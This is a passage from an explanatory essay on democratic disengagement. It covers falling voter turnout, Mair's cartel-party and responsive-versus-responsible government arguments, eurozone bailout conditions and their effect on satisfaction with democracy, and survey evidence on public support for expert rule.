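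Turnout in that election rose from about 76 per cent in 2021 to about 82 per cent. Immigration and the war in Ukraine gave Germans other reasons to vote, so the debt brake may have had nothing to do with the increase, but its prominence did not keep people at home in large numbers. The political scientist Filip Kostelka says in the University of Essex's *Voter turnout is declining around the world* (2021) that voters seem to respond when the stakes rise, as they did over Donald Trump and Brexit.

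So there may be two things that matter, how visible a constraint is and whether an election could remove it.

| Constraint | Visibility to voters | Could a new government remove it? | Link with turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailout conditions | High while the loans last | Only with great difficulty | Falls of about 5 points in some studies, none in another |
| Non-party ministers | Fairly high | Yes, at once | About 0.2 points lower for an average cabinet |
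| National fiscal rules | Usually low | Often | No robust effect |
| Foreign shareholdings | Very low | Not quickly | About 1.6 points lower when they rise from 20 to 40 per cent of GDP |

The first three rows fit the idea that people stay at home when they can see a constraint but cannot vote it out. Foreign shareholdings do not fit, because hardly anyone knows how large they are, though voters might notice them indirectly if parties respond to investors by offering similar programmes. The effect of foreign ownership may also be less secure than it looks, because a later study of turnout in 607 elections, described below, found no significant link with flows of foreign direct investment. However, that study did not test the easily sold shareholdings for which Marshall and Fisher found the strongest effect. With only four kinds of constraint to compare, the pattern is at best a reason for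 further research.

### Generations and more frequent elections

Turnout has fallen in many places where voting has become easier. Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer (2024), in *Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies*, still regard this as a puzzle and suggest that a weakening sense of civic duty may be responsible. *The Generational and Institutional Sources of the Global Decline in Voter Turnout* (Kostelka and Blais, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to explain the decline, using data on 1,421 national elections held between 1945 and 2017. Typical turnout fell from over 77 per cent in the late 1960s to 67 per cent after 2010.

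Their main explanation is that younger generations, who vote less, are replacing older ones. They argue that people who grow up in a prosperous society defer less to authority and to social norms, including the norm that voting is a duty, even if their own families are poor. They compared people born before and after their country's GDP per head reached $12,000 in 2011 prices, which was Britain's level in 1960. In surveys from many countries, those born after had a 62 per cent chance of voting, compared with 68 per cent for those born before. They also tried other thresholds from $6,000 to $18,000, and the gap was largest at $12,000.

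The second explanation is that people now have more elections to vote in. French citizens could vote in three elections in the three years before the 1978 legislative election, and in nine in the three years before the 2017 one. In EU countries, the average number of elected institutions rose from 4.1 in the 1960s to 5.4 in the 2010s. Voters may feel that they have already done their duty, and parties have to spread their money and volunteers more thinly.

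Kostelka and Blais then estimated how much each change contributed to the 8-point decline in turnout across 18 democracies between the 1960s and the 2010s. The lower estimates come from a model that also allows turnout to differ by decade for unknown reasons, so they may understate the effects of the measured causes.

| Source of the decline | Lower estimate (points) | Higher estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
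| Generational replacement | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Elective institutions | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Changes in party competition | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The remaining 0.8 to 3.2 points could be due to delegation or to any other cause the model omits. Non-party ministers could account for little of this. If their average share of posts had risen from zero to 15 per cent, the main estimate by Angelucci and colleagues would imply a fall in turnout of about half a point.

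Delegation could also have contributed to the causes that Kostelka and Blais did measure. They argue that new elective institutions lower turnout partly because they make existing ones less important. When a national parliament passes powers to the European Parliament or a regional assembly, national elections decide less, much as they do when it passes powers to an agency.

Depoliticization may have reduced turnout more than it appears, because the generational effect could include some of its influence. Kostelka and Blais cite a study of eight democracies in which people born after 1960 voted less than their elders, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for civic duty and external efficacy, the belief that government responds to citizens. Perhaps younger people learned that governments would not respond to them because they grew up when so many decisions were already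 outside politicians' control.

The timing makes it unlikely that growing up under delegation is a main cause of the generational decline in turnout. Kostelka and Blais date the less dutiful generations from Americans born in 1941 and Britons born around 1960, who were adults well before most of the central bank reforms and fiscal rules of the 1990s. If growing up under delegation had a large further effect, people born since 1981 should vote less than baby boomers did at the same age. Kostelka and Blais found no significant difference between the two groups after accounting for affluence. No statistical method can fully separate the effects of age, generation and period, because any two of them determine the third, but this result does not support the idea that delegation produced a new generation of non-voters.

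An earlier study by Kostelka and Blais casts doubt on Angelucci and colleagues' view that non-party ministers lower turnout by making people frustrated with democracy. The study followed the same people through elections and found that their satisfaction with democracy beforehand was unrelated to whether they voted. Those who voted were generally more satisfied afterwards, so a survey taken after an election could make dissatisfaction look like a cause of abstention when it is partly a result.

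Turnout fell in 13 of the 20 countries that Angelucci and colleagues studied, but not in Sweden, where it has remained fairly stable. Swedish governments agreed on a spending rule and a balanced-budget rule in the late 1990s and early 2000s and wrote both into law in 2010.

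## Parties caught between voters and outside obligations

Swedish governments chose their own budget rules, so the parties could defend those rules as their own policy. Parties are in a harder position when a lender or a treaty requires something their voters reject. The Irish political scientist Peter Mair thought that European governments increasingly faced this conflict and that their parties had lost the means of dealing with it. The eurozone bailouts support part of his argument. Satisfaction with democracy fell steeply in the countries that had to accept outside conditions, and some established parties collapsed. But many voters moved to new parties instead of giving up on voting.

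### Responsive and responsible government

A responsive government does what voters ask. A responsible government is prudent and consistent, and it honours treaties, debts and the commitments of earlier governments. Voters generally want both. Mair (2009) argued in *Representative versus responsible government* that the two were becoming incompatible and that the conflict was one of the main causes of discontent with Western democracy.

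His argument starts with the debts, pension promises and treaties that every government leaves to the next, few of which expire at an election. A party that takes office in a eurozone country also cannot set interest rates or devalue the currency, so it can honestly promise voters only policies that fit within these limits.

Parties once had ways of managing the conflict between voters' wishes and outside obligations. Mair describes the mass parties of the twentieth century in a chapter of *Ruling the Void* (Crawford and Mair, 2020), which an editor assembled from his drafts after he died in 2011 (Tribune, *How the centre killed democracy*, 2024). These parties stood at the centre of networks of trade unions, churches and social clubs. The leader of a workers' party could use such a network to learn what supporters wanted and, when the party had to disappoint them, to help persuade them that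 it had no choice. The unions, churches and clubs have since lost members, and parties have loosened their ties to them. Party leaders now often pay more attention to focus groups than to conference delegates.

Parties also moved closer to the state. Public money replaced much of what members used to pay, laws began to regulate how parties run themselves, and winning office became an end in itself. Mair concluded that parties had grown more distant from their voters and more like each other. He insisted that the withdrawal was mutual, as citizens retreated into private life and politicians into the institutions of government. Opposition then came increasingly from outside the established parties. In his final papers, he described a division of labour in which the old parties govern responsibly but represent voters poorly, while populist parties represent voters but do not govern responsibly.

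In *Bini Smaghi vs. the Parties*, Mair (2011) used Ireland's fiscal crisis as a test case to question the idea of a chain of delegation that starts with voters. Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, which Irish voters had not chosen, pressed the Irish parties to put the country's financial obligations ahead of electoral considerations. Fianna Fáil, which had accepted the bailout, fell from 42 per cent of the vote in 2007 to 17 per cent in 2011, but the parties that replaced it inherited the loan and its conditions.

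### The cartel party

In 1995 Peter Mair and Richard Katz described a new type of party, the cartel party, which has weak roots in society, depends on the state for money and differs little from its competitors in policy. The name compares such parties to firms that agree to limit competition. A party that still receives public funds after losing an election has less to fear from defeat.

At that point Mair thought that parties were adapting. Rulers could still learn from elections whether the public was pleased, and voters could judge a government on its record even if they could not choose its programme. Andeweg (2019), in *Peter Mair on representative democracy*, traces how Mair became more pessimistic. By 2006 he was calling his earlier interpretation "far too sanguine", and by 2009 he thought the decline could not be reversed. By then, outside constraints had almost entirely replaced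 the cartel in his argument.

If parties limit voters' choice because it suits them, they should become more alike even on issues that no treaty or lender constrains, such as policing or abortion. Cutting their subsidies or making it easier for new parties to compete might then restore some choice. If outside obligations limit the choice instead, parties should converge mainly on economic policy, and a new party would face the same limits as soon as it took office.

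Mair also noted that parties in most European countries were grouping into two blocs, which made it easier for voters to throw out a government. He accepted that this strengthened accountability but thought it inadequate when both blocs would pursue similar policies. Andeweg thinks Mair undervalued elections in which voters judge a government's performance. The Irish election of 2011 shows the merits of both positions. Voters exercised real power by removing the government they blamed, but they could not get rid of the loan conditions.

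### Technocrats and populists

When established parties no longer connect voters to policy, others can claim to do the job better. Populists promise to carry out what the people want, and technocrats promise to do what works. Daniele Caramani argued in the *American Political Science Review* in 2017 that the two have more in common than their mutual hostility suggests. Both assume that society has a single common good, which populists find in the people's will and technocrats in expert reasoning, so both see little need for an opposition. Party government instead assumes that groups have conflicting interests and that parties have to compete and bargain on their behalf.

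In their 2021 book *Technopopulism*, Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that successful politicians increasingly appeal to both the people and expertise. Emmanuel Macron ran for the French presidency in 2017 as an outsider to the old parties and as a competent reformer who would take good ideas from left and right. Italy's Five Star Movement attacked the political class and treated ordinary citizens as a neglected source of expertise.

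Politicians like these do not fit Mair's division between parties that govern and parties that protest. Five Star entered government in 2018 with the right-wing League, under Giuseppe Conte, a law professor who belonged to neither party. The European Commission rejected the coalition's first budget, which planned a deficit of 2.4 per cent of GDP, and the coalition settled for about 2 per cent. It still introduced a version of the income benefit that Five Star had promised. An outside constraint can therefore make a party give up part of its programme but not all of it.

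*Technocratic governments* (2015) defends non-party cabinets against critics who blame technocrats for the loss of choice, arguing that many critics hold these cabinets to unrealistic democratic standards. It traces the fair criticisms to wider changes that Mair identified, including the growing use of experts and the convergence of mainstream parties. Replacing a cabinet of experts with party politicians would not reverse either of these changes.

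### Greece in 2015

Syriza, a left-wing party that had won less than 5 per cent of the vote in 2009, won the Greek election of January 2015 with 36 per cent. It had promised to end the austerity that came with the country's loans while keeping the euro. Its leader, Alexis Tsipras, spent five months negotiating with the lenders, then called a referendum on their latest terms and campaigned for a No vote. By the time Greeks voted on 5 July, the government had closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

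More than 60 per cent of voters rejected the terms. About a week later Tsipras accepted a deal that both Turnbull-Dugarte and Andeweg describe as harsher than the one voters had turned down. Turnbull-Dugarte calls this an extreme example of people being able to vote but not to choose.

However, Greeks had also told pollsters that they wanted to keep the euro, and the referendum did not cover what they would give up to keep it. Rejecting every offer could have forced Greece out of the currency. Tsipras broke his promise on austerity but kept the one on the euro, so he may have been responding to the preference that more of his voters would have put first, though no vote was held on that choice.

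The outside obligations Greece faced during the eurozone crisis were partly the result of elections in other countries. Alonso (2014) argues in *You can vote but you cannot choose* that governments in the core of the eurozone stayed responsive to their own citizens, while those on the periphery had to be responsible towards their partners. The German parliament, for example, had to approve new loans to Greece, and its members answered to German taxpayers.

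Dozens of Syriza's members of parliament refused to support the agreement, which passed with votes from the opposition. Tsipras resigned and called another election for September. Syriza won again with 35 per cent, although it had failed to end austerity. Its main rival, New Democracy, had voted for the same deal, so replacing the government would not have changed the policy. The rebels ran as a new party, Popular Unity, which narrowly missed the 3 per cent needed to enter parliament. Voters who still wanted to reject the terms could choose the Communists or the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn, neither of which had any prospect of governing.

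### Satisfaction with democracy after the bailouts

Greece was the most dramatic case, but satisfaction with democracy also fell in the other countries that accepted conditions. In *Democracy without Choice*, Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso (2017) analysed Eurobarometer surveys of about 152,000 people in 13 eurozone countries between 2002 and 2014. They estimated how likely a typical person in each country was to be satisfied with how democracy worked there, adjusting for education, occupation, age and sex. The table gives the average estimates for countries where the EU institutions intervened (Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain) and for the rest.

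| Year | Countries with intervention | Other eurozone countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 52% | 68% |
| 2007 | 60% | 73% |
| 2009 | 53% | 71% |
| 2010 | 45% | 65% |
| 2013 | 25% | 69% |
| 2014 | 30% | 71% |

Between 2007 and 2013, satisfaction fell by 35 points in the first group and 4 in the second. Not all of this difference was due to intervention, since the first group also had much worse recessions. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso controlled for budget deficits, earlier satisfaction and trends within each country. They estimated that intervention lowered satisfaction by 19 points in 2010, when only Greece had signed an agreement by the time of the survey, by 14 points in 2011 and by 10 points in 2012. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the interventions had begun in 2009.

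Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso attribute the fall to citizens learning how little freedom their governments had. Eurozone governments had given up a great deal of control when they adopted the euro, but citizens had little reason to notice while the economy was growing and the EU enforced its budget rules weakly. The loan agreements then made the loss of control clear. As evidence that people value this freedom, Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso cite the European Social Survey, in which 66 per cent of respondents said a government should change its plans if most people disagreed with them, and only 17 per cent said it should go ahead regardless. But the question did not mention debts or treaties, and some people might want a government to ignore public opinion if the alternative was bankruptcy.

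The evidence that people learned about their governments' autonomy is indirect, because no survey in the study asked how free respondents thought their government was. The number of people who said they had heard of the European Commission and the European Central Bank rose more in the affected countries than elsewhere, but someone can hear of the central bank without concluding that national elections no longer matter.

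Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso also compare Greece and Spain with Germany, which held down wages after its labour market reforms of 2003 to 2005. Satisfaction with democracy rose in Germany, and they attribute the contrast to German politicians having chosen the policy. This explanation is unconvincing because Germany's economy was recovering by 2007, whereas Greece and Spain went on to have unemployment above 25 per cent. The German reforms were also unpopular and provoked large protests.

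### How much of the effect was economic

A closer test is possible in Portugal, where a survey happened to be under way when European finance ministers approved the country's bailout on 16 May 2011. In *Economic Interventions, Economic Perceptions and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis*, Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte compared the 803 people interviewed before the announcement could have reached them with the 245 interviewed from the next day onwards. One Portuguese newspaper wrote that day that the country had an opportunity to change "but without being given the choice".

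Trust in the national parliament was 6.8 percentage points lower in the later group, after adjustment for age, education, occupation and sex. This is a large fall, since only 27 per cent of the whole sample trusted parliament, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to more than 13 points. The later group was also much younger, with an average age of 38 compared with 51, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this gap. Portugal had already requested the loan in April, so the comparison captures only the effect of the final approval.

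Trust in the government did not change. If people had concluded from the news that ministers were powerless, they would probably have lost confidence in ministers as well as parliament. Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte suggest that party loyalty may have hidden an effect, which the survey could not test. The announcement made people more pessimistic about the economy, especially the year ahead, so they may have seen the bailout mainly as a sign of how bad things were.

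To estimate how much this pessimism mattered, Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte used data from all EU countries between 2005 and 2015. Intervention was associated with a fall of 0.44 in satisfaction with democracy on a four-point scale, about a third of it through people's view of the economy. A one-point rise in unemployment lowered satisfaction by 0.026, entirely through economic perceptions.

The other two-thirds may include resentment at the loss of choice, but also includes everything else the model did not measure, such as a belief that corrupt politicians had caused the crisis. The cost of government borrowing, a common measure of how constrained a government is, had no effect on satisfaction. In a Spanish survey experiment that Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte cite, Alonso and Sánchez-Cuenca found that austerity made people less satisfied with democracy and that it mattered little whether the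 EU had demanded it. People may care more about being ignored by their government than about who made it ignore them.

Other research that Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte cite found that intervention strengthened support for democracy as a principle, so dissatisfaction did not necessarily turn people against democracy itself. Someone who thinks elections should decide economic policy has good reason to be dissatisfied when they do not.

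The Lisbon-based TINA project set out to ask people in bailout and creditor countries how much economic choice they thought they had. Earlier before-and-after studies did not measure this.

### Convergence, new parties and turnout

Mair's claim that parties converge is disputed even for economic policy. Turnbull-Dugarte cites Haupt, who found that globalisation brought the economic positions of left-wing and right-wing parties closer together, and Sen and Barry, who contest this. Manifestos may be the wrong place to look for convergence. Those published for the January 2015 election offered plenty of choice, because Syriza's programme differed sharply from its rivals' until it had to govern.

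Parties may also represent people better than Mair thought. Democratic Audit's *Political parties do represent their voters, but the degree of representation varies* (2016) reports that how well parties represent their voters depends on the party and the issue. Andeweg argues that voters can still tell parties apart and that the differences still affect what governments do. He also thinks Mair romanticised the age of mass parties, when leaders often told their followers what to support. On that view, voters who now switch parties are making up their own minds, and Mair was wrong to treat their inconsistency as indifference.

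New parties have widened the choice since 2010. Spain's Podemos, founded in 2014, took about a fifth of the vote the following year, and Alternative for Germany (AfD), founded in 2013, entered the national parliament in 2017. In his doctoral thesis, *Politics constrained*, Turnbull-Dugarte found that Germany's mainstream parties and their voters became more pro-European as the anti-EU AfD grew, so Germans had a clearer choice over Europe. In countries where the EU intervened, by contrast, parties on average put less emphasis on European integration at elections, although this varied between party families. Parties there may have avoided the subject because most had accepted the EU's terms or expected to.

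Recent turnout also casts doubt on the idea that voters have withdrawn irreversibly. In Poland, turnout rose from 62 per cent in 2019 to 74 per cent in 2023. In the first round of France's parliamentary elections, it rose from under 48 per cent in 2022 to almost 67 per cent in 2024. In Britain, however, it fell to about 60 per cent in 2024. Andeweg had already pointed out that few people abstain at every election and that many decide based on what is at stake. The Polish and French elections both gave voters a real chance to change who governed, and many also saw them as contests over the political system itself.

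Higher turnout does not rebuild the organisations whose decline worried Mair. In a review of *Ruling the Void*, Gordon-Farleigh (2024) suggests that disengagement may have given way to a "hyper-politics" that is less effective than the popular politics of the past. People can vote in large numbers and argue about politics every day without belonging to an organisation that could hold a party to its promises between elections.

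### Withdrawal and protest

The same constraint can lead one voter to stay at home and another to support a party that promises to break it. People can find it satisfying to express a view by voting for a protest party, even if it will never govern. A voter who dislikes the cuts but also distrusts the protest party finds no satisfaction in voting for either side and is more likely to abstain.

How voters respond to an outside constraint depends as much on the parties on offer as on the constraint itself. Turnout in Ireland rose from 67 to 70 per cent in 2011, when voters could punish Fianna Fáil by electing other familiar parties. In Portugal, the main parties of left and right had both accepted the bailout, and no new party broke through in the next few years. Turnout fell from 60 per cent in 2009 to 56 per cent in 2015. In Spain, turnout fell in 2011, before Podemos existed, and protest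 voting came later.

In Greece, protest voting and abstention both rose. Pasok, the centre-left party that signed the first loan agreement, fell from 44 per cent of the vote in 2009 to less than 5 per cent in January 2015, losing about 2.7 million votes. Over the same period, Syriza gained about 1.9 million votes and the number of people voting fell by about 700,000. These totals do not show what individual voters did, but more of the discontented seem to have turned to protest than to abstention.

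In September, after the July agreement, about 760,000 fewer people voted than in January. Syriza lost roughly 320,000 votes but kept almost the same share. Some of those who stopped voting had probably tried protest and seen it fail. Others may have been tired of voting, since this was the third national vote that year.

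## Public support for experts and the case for delegation

Some Greeks stopped voting after seeing the July 2015 referendum change nothing. Other people stay out of politics because they would rather leave it to someone else, and they may lose nothing they value when a government delegates. Many people also tell pollsters that they would like experts to decide. The case for delegation rests partly on this support and partly on an argument about when unelected bodies are entitled to govern.

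### Stealth democracy

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that Americans who seem to want more influence mostly want to stop politicians from taking advantage of them. In their view, people who could be sure that officials were not self-serving would gladly let those officials govern out of sight, like a stealth aircraft that radar doesn't detect. They would still want to know that the government would listen if they ever asked for something.

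*The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) summarises evidence from focus groups in 1997 and a national survey in 1998. In the survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought elected officials should "stop talking and just take action", and 60 per cent agreed that compromise is really selling out one's principles. Nearly a third would leave decisions to successful business people, and a similar share would leave them to "non-elected, independent experts". Almost half accepted at least one of these two options. One woman in a focus group said she stopped going to council meetings once a class no longer required it, because it was cold out and *Wheel of Fortune* was on.

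Theiss-Morse traces this impatience to a mistaken belief that everyone agrees. Eighty per cent of respondents thought Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5 per cent named crime, the most common answer. People who think everyone shares the same goals see government as a management task and suspect that politicians who argue are serving special interests. The finding is therefore an awkward basis for defending delegation, since people might want less of it if they knew how much they disagreed. Theiss-Morse doesn't recommend stealth democracy, and wants schools to teach students that ordinary people have legitimate disagreements.

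According to The Living Library's *Who do the people want to govern?*, Hibbing's later research with other colleagues proposes that people want elites to keep making the important decisions, but only after those elites have gained a deep appreciation of the problems ordinary people face.

### Whether people would join in better politics

In *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) tested the stealth theory's claim that people would withdraw from politics if they trusted politicians. They asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then asked the same question about more influence. Only 8 per cent fitted the theory by losing interest as politics became cleaner. Sixty-two per cent would be more interested if politics were cleaner and less interested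 if it were dirtier, and the other 30 per cent gave the same answer both times.

It is easy to tell a survey that one would take part in better politics, and showing both versions of the question on the same screen may have hinted at a respectable answer. Responses to a real invitation are stronger evidence. In 2006 the researchers invited people in 13 congressional districts to discuss immigration online with their member of Congress. Sixty-five per cent agreed, and 34 per cent of those assigned to a session turned up, which implies that about 22 of every 100 people invited would attend. That is a minority, and the people invited belonged to an online survey panel, whose members may be readier than most to join in. But participants had to complete four surveys, read background material and be free for an hour at a fixed time.

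People with strong stealth attitudes were more willing than others to attend, though no more likely to turn up once they had agreed. Their willingness is hard to explain if they simply want to be left alone. Neblo and colleagues think these people prefer stealth democracy to the politics they know, but would like genuine consultation even more. In a separate survey about a hypothetical session, 17 per cent of people had little or no interest in attending. Of these, 42 per cent said they did not know enough, which was the most common reason, and only 15 per cent said they had no interest in politics. Low internal efficacy, the feeling that one cannot understand politics, seems to have deterred more of them than indifference did.

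Neither side asked about delegating particular decisions. Someone could enjoy an hour with a member of Congress and still accept a committee of economists setting interest rates.

### How many people want experts to decide

In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) measured three attitudes in nine European countries: elitism (the belief that a knowledgeable few should lead), a preference for expertise, and hostility to party politics. They grouped people by their pattern of answers, and about 12 per cent had a technocratic profile. In southern and eastern Europe the figure was 13 to 20 per cent. Surveys that use a single question find far more support. According to an LSE article (2016), 83 per cent of Poles and 84 per cent of Romanians viewed decision-making by experts favourably in 2015, as did over half of Americans.

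| What people endorsed | Where | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving decisions to unelected experts, with no neutral answer on offer | United States, 1998 | Nearly a third | Theiss-Morse |
| The same, with a neutral answer | United States, 2006 | 13% | Neblo and colleagues |
| Experts making political decisions, as a fairly or very good system | Poland, 2015 | 83% | LSE |
| A technocratic pattern across three attitudes | Nine European countries | About 12% | Bertsou and Caramani |

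The single question has people judge whether expert decision-making is good without mentioning what they would give up for it. When Neblo and colleagues made this trade-off explicit, 80 per cent of Americans agreed that the people and their representatives should have the final say "rather than leaving it up to unelected experts". Younger people seem keener on experts. Persuasion's *Now Trending* reports that 51 per cent of Americans, and 59 per cent of those aged 29 and under, preferred technical experts to politicians. The gap was wider in Canada, where the figures were 55 and 71 per cent.

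People can want experts to have a role in government without wanting less democracy. Bertsou and Caramani found that people with populist attitudes also strongly favoured expertise. The technocratic group was better educated, more interested in politics and more trusting of political institutions than the populist group. *The technocratic side of populist attitudes* found that the largest group of respondents in Spain endorsed both rule by the people and a role for experts.

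Experiments that vary who decides can show which role people want experts to have. In *Bring in the Experts?*, Bertsou asked people in seven European countries to judge different ways of making a decision. They liked having experts design and carry out a policy, but letting experts make the decision itself did not change how attractive they found the process, except on the environment. In an Italian experiment, Vittori and colleagues (2024) found that people liked referendums best, but also favoured consulting experts before parliament decided. Support for experts also depends on who would otherwise decide. Americans became more supportive of the Federal Reserve's independence after learning that the president would probably gain its power.

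Experts can also make an unwelcome policy easier to accept. Vittori and colleagues (2023) found that proposals won more support when they came from technocratic ministers, especially among people ideologically inclined to oppose the proposal. The minister's background made no difference among people already inclined to agree. A party with an unpopular measure to pass therefore has a reason to appoint an expert even if the expert takes none of the blame.

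Most of this research concerns replacing politicians with experts, which is a more drastic change than creating a regulator. *Experts replacing governments?* (Vittori and Paulis, 2024) explicitly excludes independent bodies within a representative system from its definition of technocracy. A person could reject government by experts and still want an independent agency to license medicines.

### Whether feeling powerless leads people to want experts

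Chiru and Enyedi (2022), in *Who wants technocrats?*, surveyed 10,719 people in nine European and Latin American countries in 2017. They scored support for technocracy from 0 to 1, using two statements: that the country would be better governed if politicians "got out of the way" for non-political experts, and that experts should make political decisions. People with the lowest external efficacy, who felt that they had no say and politicians did not care what they thought, scored about 0.15 higher than those with the highest. People with the most authoritarian values, measured by their views on obedience in children and harsh sentences, scored about 0.20 higher than those with the least. Both patterns appeared in every country.

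Yet supporters were not generally marginalized. Highly educated people scored about 0.04 higher than the least educated, and people who were better off, belonged to more clubs and associations, or had more trust in political institutions were also slightly more favourable. Some supporters may see experts as people like themselves.

There are good reasons to expect that a sense of powerlessness and delegation to experts each encourage the other. Someone who thinks politicians ignore her has little to lose if experts replace them. If non-party ministers frustrate voters, as Angelucci and colleagues argue, delegation would make people feel powerless. Bad party government could also cause both the sense of powerlessness and the support for experts.

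A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations, but it offers some clues. Low efficacy was associated with support for experts even in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. These countries had no recent experience of technocratic cabinets, so such cabinets cannot have produced the link there, although central banks and regulators might have. Support was also about 0.07 higher in countries that had lived under a fully technocratic cabinet than in those that had not. Chiru and Enyedi call technocracy "a slippery slope" for this reason, but the only countries in the survey that had lived under such a cabinet were Greece and Romania, where citizens had other reasons to distrust politicians.

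Neblo and colleagues report that their online sessions raised participants' external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like them. A similar experiment could ask participants some months later whether they wanted experts in charge. If they supported this less than people randomly left out of the sessions did, feeling powerless would be one cause of support for experts. This matters for the case for delegation, because people who turn to experts after being ignored have not clearly consented to having less say.

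### The argument from results

Even overwhelming public support would not prove that unelected bodies should have power, since people can support arrangements that treat others unfairly. The most developed argument for such bodies comes from debates about the European Union and has four premises.

1. Good results can make a decision legitimate even if citizens had little say in it.
2. On some matters, an independent body gets better results for nearly everyone than politicians facing an election would.
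3. Governments can confine these bodies to such matters and leave decisions about who gains and who loses to elected politicians.
4. Elected politicians set the terms of the delegation, and democracies already accept similar delegation at home.

The claim about results comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he described input legitimacy as government by the people and output legitimacy as government for the people. Under majority rule, the losing side must accept defeat, which it will do more readily if it sees the winners as members of the same community. Scharpf thought Europeans lacked this common identity. Output legitimacy requires only that people share some lasting interests and that institutions serve those interests reliably. During the euro crisis, he argued that the currency union was undermining both kinds of legitimacy.

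Vittori and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge a decision process mainly by whether they like its results. This supports Scharpf's idea when nearly everyone can like the outcome. But if a policy takes money from one group and gives it to another, the losers get a bad result and have no say in the decision.

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, proposed a limit that avoids this problem. In *Regulating Europe* (1996) and later work, he argued that governments may delegate policies that increase efficiency but should leave redistribution to elected majorities. Unsafe medicines, pollution and monopolies make a society poorer as a whole, and an agency that corrects them can in principle leave everyone better off. Politicians may do this badly because they have to think about the next election, whereas an agency can take a longer view. A duty to give reasons and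 review by the courts keep the agency within its mandate. Expertise cannot settle how much one person should lose for another to gain, so that decision needs a vote. CIDOB (2025), a research centre in Barcelona, makes the broader point that liberal democracy has always limited majority rule, and notes that some scholars see experts as part of a new separation of powers.

Majone's limit is hard to apply. Suppose that banning a food additive is worth £100 million to consumers and costs manufacturers £40 million. Society gains a net £60 million, but manufacturers are worse off unless someone compensates them, which a food regulator usually cannot do. If the limit rules out every policy with losers, agencies can do very little. If it allows any policy whose gains exceed its losses, it also allows a good deal of redistribution.

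Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, defended the EU in 2002 by comparing it with real national democracies. The EU's unelected bodies mostly handle matters such as central banking, constitutional review, technical regulation and trade negotiations, which national governments also insulate from elections. Decisions on taxes, pensions, health care and schools, which voters care about most, remain largely national. Moravcsik also argued that insulation can make a political system more representative. A tariff may bring a few producers large profits while adding pennies to everyone else's shopping. The producers will lobby for it and the shoppers will hardly notice, so a body that lobbyists cannot easily reach may serve the majority better than a parliament does. This is probably the best argument for delegation, because it is based on voters' own interests.

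The comparison works less well for the European Central Bank, whose mandate only a treaty change can alter. Moravcsik acknowledged that the bank was more independent than its national counterparts.

Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied to both Majone and Moravcsik in 2006 by asking how anyone would know that unelected bodies were giving citizens what they wanted. They argued that people form many of their political opinions by hearing rival politicians argue and choosing between them. If no opposition offers a different direction for EU policy, most people never form a view of it. The low interest that Moravcsik observed could therefore be a result of delegation rather than a justification for it. Even if the policies happened to suit people, nothing would ensure that they continued to. Citizens who disliked the policies would have no alternative EU government to vote for and might turn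 against the EU itself.

The American survey gives this reply some support, since people who rarely encounter a real argument over policy can easily imagine that everyone agrees. But creating a contest is difficult. Since 2014 the main European parties have named candidates for president of the European Commission, a reform close to what Follesdal and Hix had in mind. Turnout stayed at about 43 per cent in 2014 and rose to about 51 per cent in 2019. After the 2019 election, national leaders gave the job to Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been a candidate.

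### Interest rates, bank rescues and welfare claims

Majone distinguishes efficiency from redistribution, and interest rate decisions involve both. Nearly everyone can gain from removing the inflation bias, but how fast to bring inflation down after an oil shock is a choice about who loses. By Majone's standard, elected politicians should give the central bank guidance on that choice as well as an inflation target.

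The case for leaving bank rescues to experts is that a banking panic hurts almost everyone and officials may have only a weekend to stop it, but someone still has to bear the losses. In March 2013 eurozone finance ministers agreed a rescue for Cyprus that would have taken 6.75 per cent of bank deposits below €100,000 and 9.9 per cent of larger ones. The Cypriot parliament rejected it. Under the deal that followed, small depositors lost nothing, while people with more than €100,000 in the Bank of Cyprus eventually had 47.5 per cent of the excess converted into shares. Both plans aimed to prevent the banking system from collapsing, but they imposed the losses on different people. Legislators can settle much of this in advance by setting the order in which shareholders, lenders and depositors lose money, and leave an agency to judge when a bank has failed, which is roughly how EU law now works.

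Deciding who qualifies for welfare is redistribution, so on Majone's view parliament should do it. Checking whether a particular person meets the rules involves a similar choice, though it seems more technical. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 claimants do not qualify. A strict check stops 1,800 of them but wrongly refuses 3,000 eligible people. A lenient check stops only 1,000 but wrongly refuses 500. The strict check therefore prevents 800 more improper payments and wrongly refuses 2,500 more people. Better data might reduce both kinds of error, but no expert can say how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to stop one improper payment. Officials or contractors often make that choice when they design the check, and parliament may never discuss it.

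## Consultation that does not affect the decision

A government designing a strict check on welfare claims can ask claimants for their views first. If officials have already settled the design, they give up little by asking, and the consultation may make the policy easier to defend even though the claimants had no influence on it. Experiments suggest that people like being asked but care much more about the decision itself, and that ignoring a public recommendation can lose a government more support than never asking for one.

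### Arnstein's ladder and the meaning of influence

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens over the result, using examples from American programmes against poverty and urban decay. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to "educate" or "cure" people. Arnstein does not count these as participation. She calls the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may be able to speak or even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens real power.

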